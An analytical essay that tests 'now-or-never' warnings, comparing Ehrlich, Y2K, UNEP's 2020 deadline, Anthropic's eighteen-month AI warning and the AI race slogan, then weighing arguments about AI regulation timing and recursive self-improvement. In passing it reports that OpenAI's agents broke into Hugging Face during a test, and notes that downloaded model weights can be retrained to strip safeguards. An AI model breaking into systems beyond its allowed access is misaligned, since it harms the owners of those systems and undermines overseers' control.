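People who build AI have also made forecasts that failed. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in January 2026, lists three for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to write 90% of all software code.

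A bet makes a miss hard to deny. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a bet on the future of self-driving cars that the journalist Timothy Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made in 2010 and that came due in March 2026. Lee won, and the two discussed the result on his podcast. But sixteen years is a long time to wait, and newcomers have no record at all. A single grade can also hide large differences between predictions. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters explained that their 80% grade for company finances was an average of two predictions, and that revenue had been ahead of the forecast, so the other, company valuation, must have been well behind.

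A warning is also good evidence when the people who give it lose by it. A bank that announces it must spend millions on repairs probably believes the repairs are necessary. But some people who seem to lose actually gain, such as a large company that can afford a rule its rivals can't. And the people with the most to lose may deny a true warning for decades, as tobacco companies did. People who stand to gain from a warning can also be right. Harry Markopolos, who took evidence against Madoff to American regulators six times, had worked for a competing firm.

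The seventh test is whether people can do what the advocate asks in the time available, and whether it would work. An urgent appeal for something impossible wastes effort that could go to a smaller measure. But we shouldn't dismiss a danger because someone proposes a bad remedy for it. Before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the marine scientist Ivor van Heerden warned that the New Orleans levees couldn't withstand such a storm. Engineers later needed about six years to rebuild the city's defenses. A listener in 2002 could have correctly objected that there was no time to build new levees, but the city could still have planned a better evacuation.

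Finally, if the same advocate would have made the same claim ten years ago, it probably isn't a response to anything that has happened since. This test is unfair to warnings about constant risks. An astronomer who asks for a better search for dangerous asteroids could have made the same request in 1995 and been right both times, although the request is no more urgent now if the risk hasn't changed.

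### Five claims compared

In the table, "yes" always counts in the claim's favor.

| Test | *The Population Bomb* | Year 2000 bug | UNEP's "last chance", 2016 | Anthropic's eighteen months | "We must win the AI race now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names what closes the window | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Date follows from it | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Late action is much worse | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
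| Gives odds and what would count against it | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Keeps score | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| People who lose by it also say it | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| The action is possible in time and works | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Depends on something new, or keeps a fixed date | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Ehrlich named a cause, population outgrowing the food supply, but he based his date on opinions about how much food India could grow. He thought the famines were already unavoidable, so by his own reasoning acting at once would not have prevented them, and a later fall in births still helped. He gave no odds on his opening page, though his dates could be proved wrong. His bet with Simon was about metals, and he never accepted that the famine forecast had failed. India's government agreed that population growth was a problem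 and was paying for birth control, but one of its diplomats rejected the famine forecast. The compulsory birth control and aid cuts Ehrlich wanted would have done great harm. William Vogt had already made much the same argument as Ehrlich in *Road to Survival* in 1948.

The year 2000 bug had a definite cause, which determined its date. Small shops could safely wait for failures, but large banks couldn't. Officials rarely gave odds, although the predicted failure rate for embedded chips could be tested, and tests showed it was wrong. The Senate committee reviewed the outcome and admitted some surprises, but it was judging its own campaign. Companies that had to pay for the repairs called for them, as did consultants who profited, and the repairs worked. A programmer who gave the warning in 1989 would have named the same date as one who gave it in 1999, whereas habitual deadlines tend to stay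 the same distance away as time passes.

UNEP could cite the carbon budget, but the budget didn't imply a 2020 deadline, and scientists soon enlarged it. Missing the deadline put the 1.5°C target out of reach, but later cuts were still worth making. UNEP gave odds for its scenarios but not for its "last chance" claim. It tracked the outcome well, though slowly, by measuring the emissions gap every year and eventually declaring the target lost. Governments that would have to pay for the cuts had endorsed the target in Paris, though few planned cuts on that scale. The cuts were technically possible and would have worked, but politics made them very unlikely. UNEP had been pointing to 2020 since 2013, so it wasn't moving the date to keep people alarmed.

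Anthropic based its urgency on the growth of AI's abilities, which outsiders could measure. On the hardest section of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best score had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, close to human experts' 81.2%. In 2014 nobody could have pointed to anything similar. The eighteen-month deadline followed only loosely from this growth. It fell in the middle of the period covered by the company's 2023 warning, but Anthropic admitted that it didn't know when the dangers would arrive. It feared that laws passed late would be hasty, which is plausible, but hasty laws could still work.

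Anthropic gave no odds in that statement and didn't say what evidence would count against it. It did revisit its 2023 warning, which is a partial check on its own record. New rules would burden the company, but it has other interests too. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that when the company proposed stronger rules in 2026, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court. California passed a transparency law eleven months after the original statement, so the action was possible, but Anthropic now thinks transparency isn't enough.

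The claim about the AI race has many versions, and this paragraph judges the usual one. Some people who make it explain how a short lead could become permanent, through AI that improves itself, but many only name the rival. The claim usually includes no date, and there is little evidence that the country in second place couldn't catch up. Politicians who use it rarely give odds or return to old predictions. AI companies and officials who want larger budgets make the claim most often, and they stand to gain from it. A country can move faster, but speed doesn't stop others from copying its models. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, so the slogan is old, though the evidence that AI speeds up research is new.

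Adding up the answers would be a mistake. A claim that fails the third test isn't really a now-or-never claim, however well it does on the rest. A claim that fails only the seventh may describe a real danger but needs a better remedy. The tests also come partly from the first three cases in the table, so we should expect them to fit those cases. Clarke and Eddy's method has the same weakness.

### AI as a normal technology

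The race slogan is a weak argument for hurrying, but there are better ones, based on four mechanisms that could close the window for acting on AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the most developed case against urgency. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to turn it into products and people have to change how they work.

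Electricity hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings before they gained much from it. According to one survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If AI spreads this slowly, governments should have time to see harms and correct them.

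### Released models can't be recalled

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is the most certain of the four mechanisms. Once a developer lets people download them, no later law can recover every copy, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model, for example to remove its safeguards.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to models gains very little time. Freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, and AI has no bottleneck like the enriched uranium that makes nuclear weapons easier to control. They also recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who released some, before courts and officials undid the restrictions. They would rather make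 society harder to damage by helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws and by screening synthetic biology orders more carefully.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help with this. But the choice of whether to test comes up again with every new model, so no single year is the last chance to make it.

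They also point out that monitoring data centers becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, which gives supporters of strict controls a reason to hurry. Suppose the cost of training a model with a particular dangerous ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years. Inspectors might be able to watch everyone who can spend $1 billion, but not everyone who can spend $12 million. Controls on data centers could therefore work now and fail later, which makes it urgent to decide whether they are worth having.

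### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem regulators face with any new technology. Early on, they can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and consumers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded gasoline is a good example.

The dilemma is as much a warning against acting too early as against acting too late. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses it to explain why the company at first asked mainly for transparency. He thinks detailed laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The European Union had this problem with its AI law, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024. Narayanan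 and Kapoor add that early rules can fix categories in place. For example, a rule that labels all of insurance "high-risk" treats a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that refuses claims.

Late regulation has also often worked. Narayanan and Kapoor list American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and aviation as industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation held them accountable for it. Amodei himself wants an AI regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created in 1958, more than fifty years after the first powered flight.

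But society survived the accidents in this history, so inspectors could learn from each plane crash in a way that wouldn't be possible after a disaster that ended civilization. The dilemma therefore supports urgency mainly if the first serious accident could be irreversible, and that needs separate evidence. Collingridge himself advised keeping technologies flexible and mistakes easy to correct, which favors reversible rules that impose little burden over a sweeping law passed in a hurry.

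### Laws take years

Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If a law takes three years to write, pass and enforce, and the danger is two years away, lawmakers needed to start a year ago. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years after the Commission proposed the law. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and outside audits.

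Legislatures can move much faster when they are frightened, though. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Slow lawmaking is partly a choice, so it can't by itself establish a last possible date for acting. But the Patriot Act is a poor model for quick lawmaking, and a testing agency needs trained staff and reliable tests, which Congress can't produce in six weeks.

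Lawmakers could make a trigger-based commitment like the one in Anthropic's safety policy. They would create the agency and the tests now, since that work is slow, but companies would face the strict, expensive requirements only if the tests found dangerous abilities. That would also help with the Collingridge dilemma, because lawmakers wouldn't have to guess when those abilities would appear.

### AI speeds up AI research

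The newest mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. If this happens fast enough, AI could become unmanageable before governments react. The main evidence is METR's estimate of a doubling in speed at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

Faster progress isn't necessarily runaway progress. Suppose the next doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling after that takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and an unlimited number of them would fit into five years (12 ÷ 0.2 = 60 months). If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, they take 12, 13.2, 14.5 months and so on, and progress slows down. Whether progress runs away depends on whether the ratio of each doubling time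 to the previous one stays below one. Von Foerster's population equation described the same kind of runaway growth, and it failed when parents began to have fewer children.

Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He breaks the cycle into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings persuaded him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but made him only moderately more confident of an explosion afterward. The second step is the doubtful one, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A doubling in speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest version of this objection, but a shortage could still come later.

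The gains may also be narrower than they look. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration that seems to have begun with the "reasoning" models of 2024, but warned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up as much. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research? (2026)* tested this directly. AI agents produced two research papers, which researchers who had written two human papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers complained of badly motivated experiments, no new contribution and impenetrable writing.

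Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The result dates from July 2026, so newer models may already do better. It still shows that AI was then better at finishing a well-defined task than at choosing a worthwhile question. But AI can speed up research a great deal if people choose the questions and AI does most of the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally replied that AI's risks come mainly from its use in the world, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't matter much by itself. That now looks like the weakest part of their case. They have since written that an attacker doesn't need to wait while organizations slowly adopt a technology. And OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before they were in ordinary use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly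 and that strict speed limits apply to its progress.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test of AI-written research regularly, partly for early warning. They should move toward urgency if the agents' papers begin to pass review, and their opponents should become less confident if the papers keep failing while scores on checkable tasks rise sharply.

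Skeptics should face the fourth test too, and Narayanan and Kapoor do better on it than most. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions could turn out to be wrong, but their broader thesis is harder to test. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they describe its core as an account of how technology affects society that many readers find almost tautological. Because nearly everyone already accepts that account, it can't settle whether to act urgently.

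### True warnings that fail and false ones that pass

Yandell Henderson's 1925 warning about leaded gasoline would have failed several of the tests. He gave no date and no odds, and the companies that stood to lose denied the danger. A listener who only counted how many tests the warning passed would have ignored it, even though Henderson's reasoning about what would end the chance to act was sound.

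The swine flu warning of 1976 would have seemed much more credible than a habitual one. A new strain had killed a soldier at an American army base, and the deadline had a clear basis, since vaccination takes weeks to organize and would have been nearly useless after an epidemic. Respected scientists gave the warning, and the government that had to pay for the program agreed. Officials vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare paralyzing illness. The decision may have been reasonable given what officials knew in March, but they went ahead even after no new outbreak appeared over the summer.

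Advocates can also learn to pass the tests. Anyone can add a mechanism and a probability to a press release, and von Foerster's doomsday prediction had a formula that gave the date to two decimal places of a year. A long public record is harder to fake, as is support from people who will lose money as a result. Those two tests deserve extra weight when the listener can't judge the mechanism, but they are also the ones that a newcomer with a true warning is most likely to fail.
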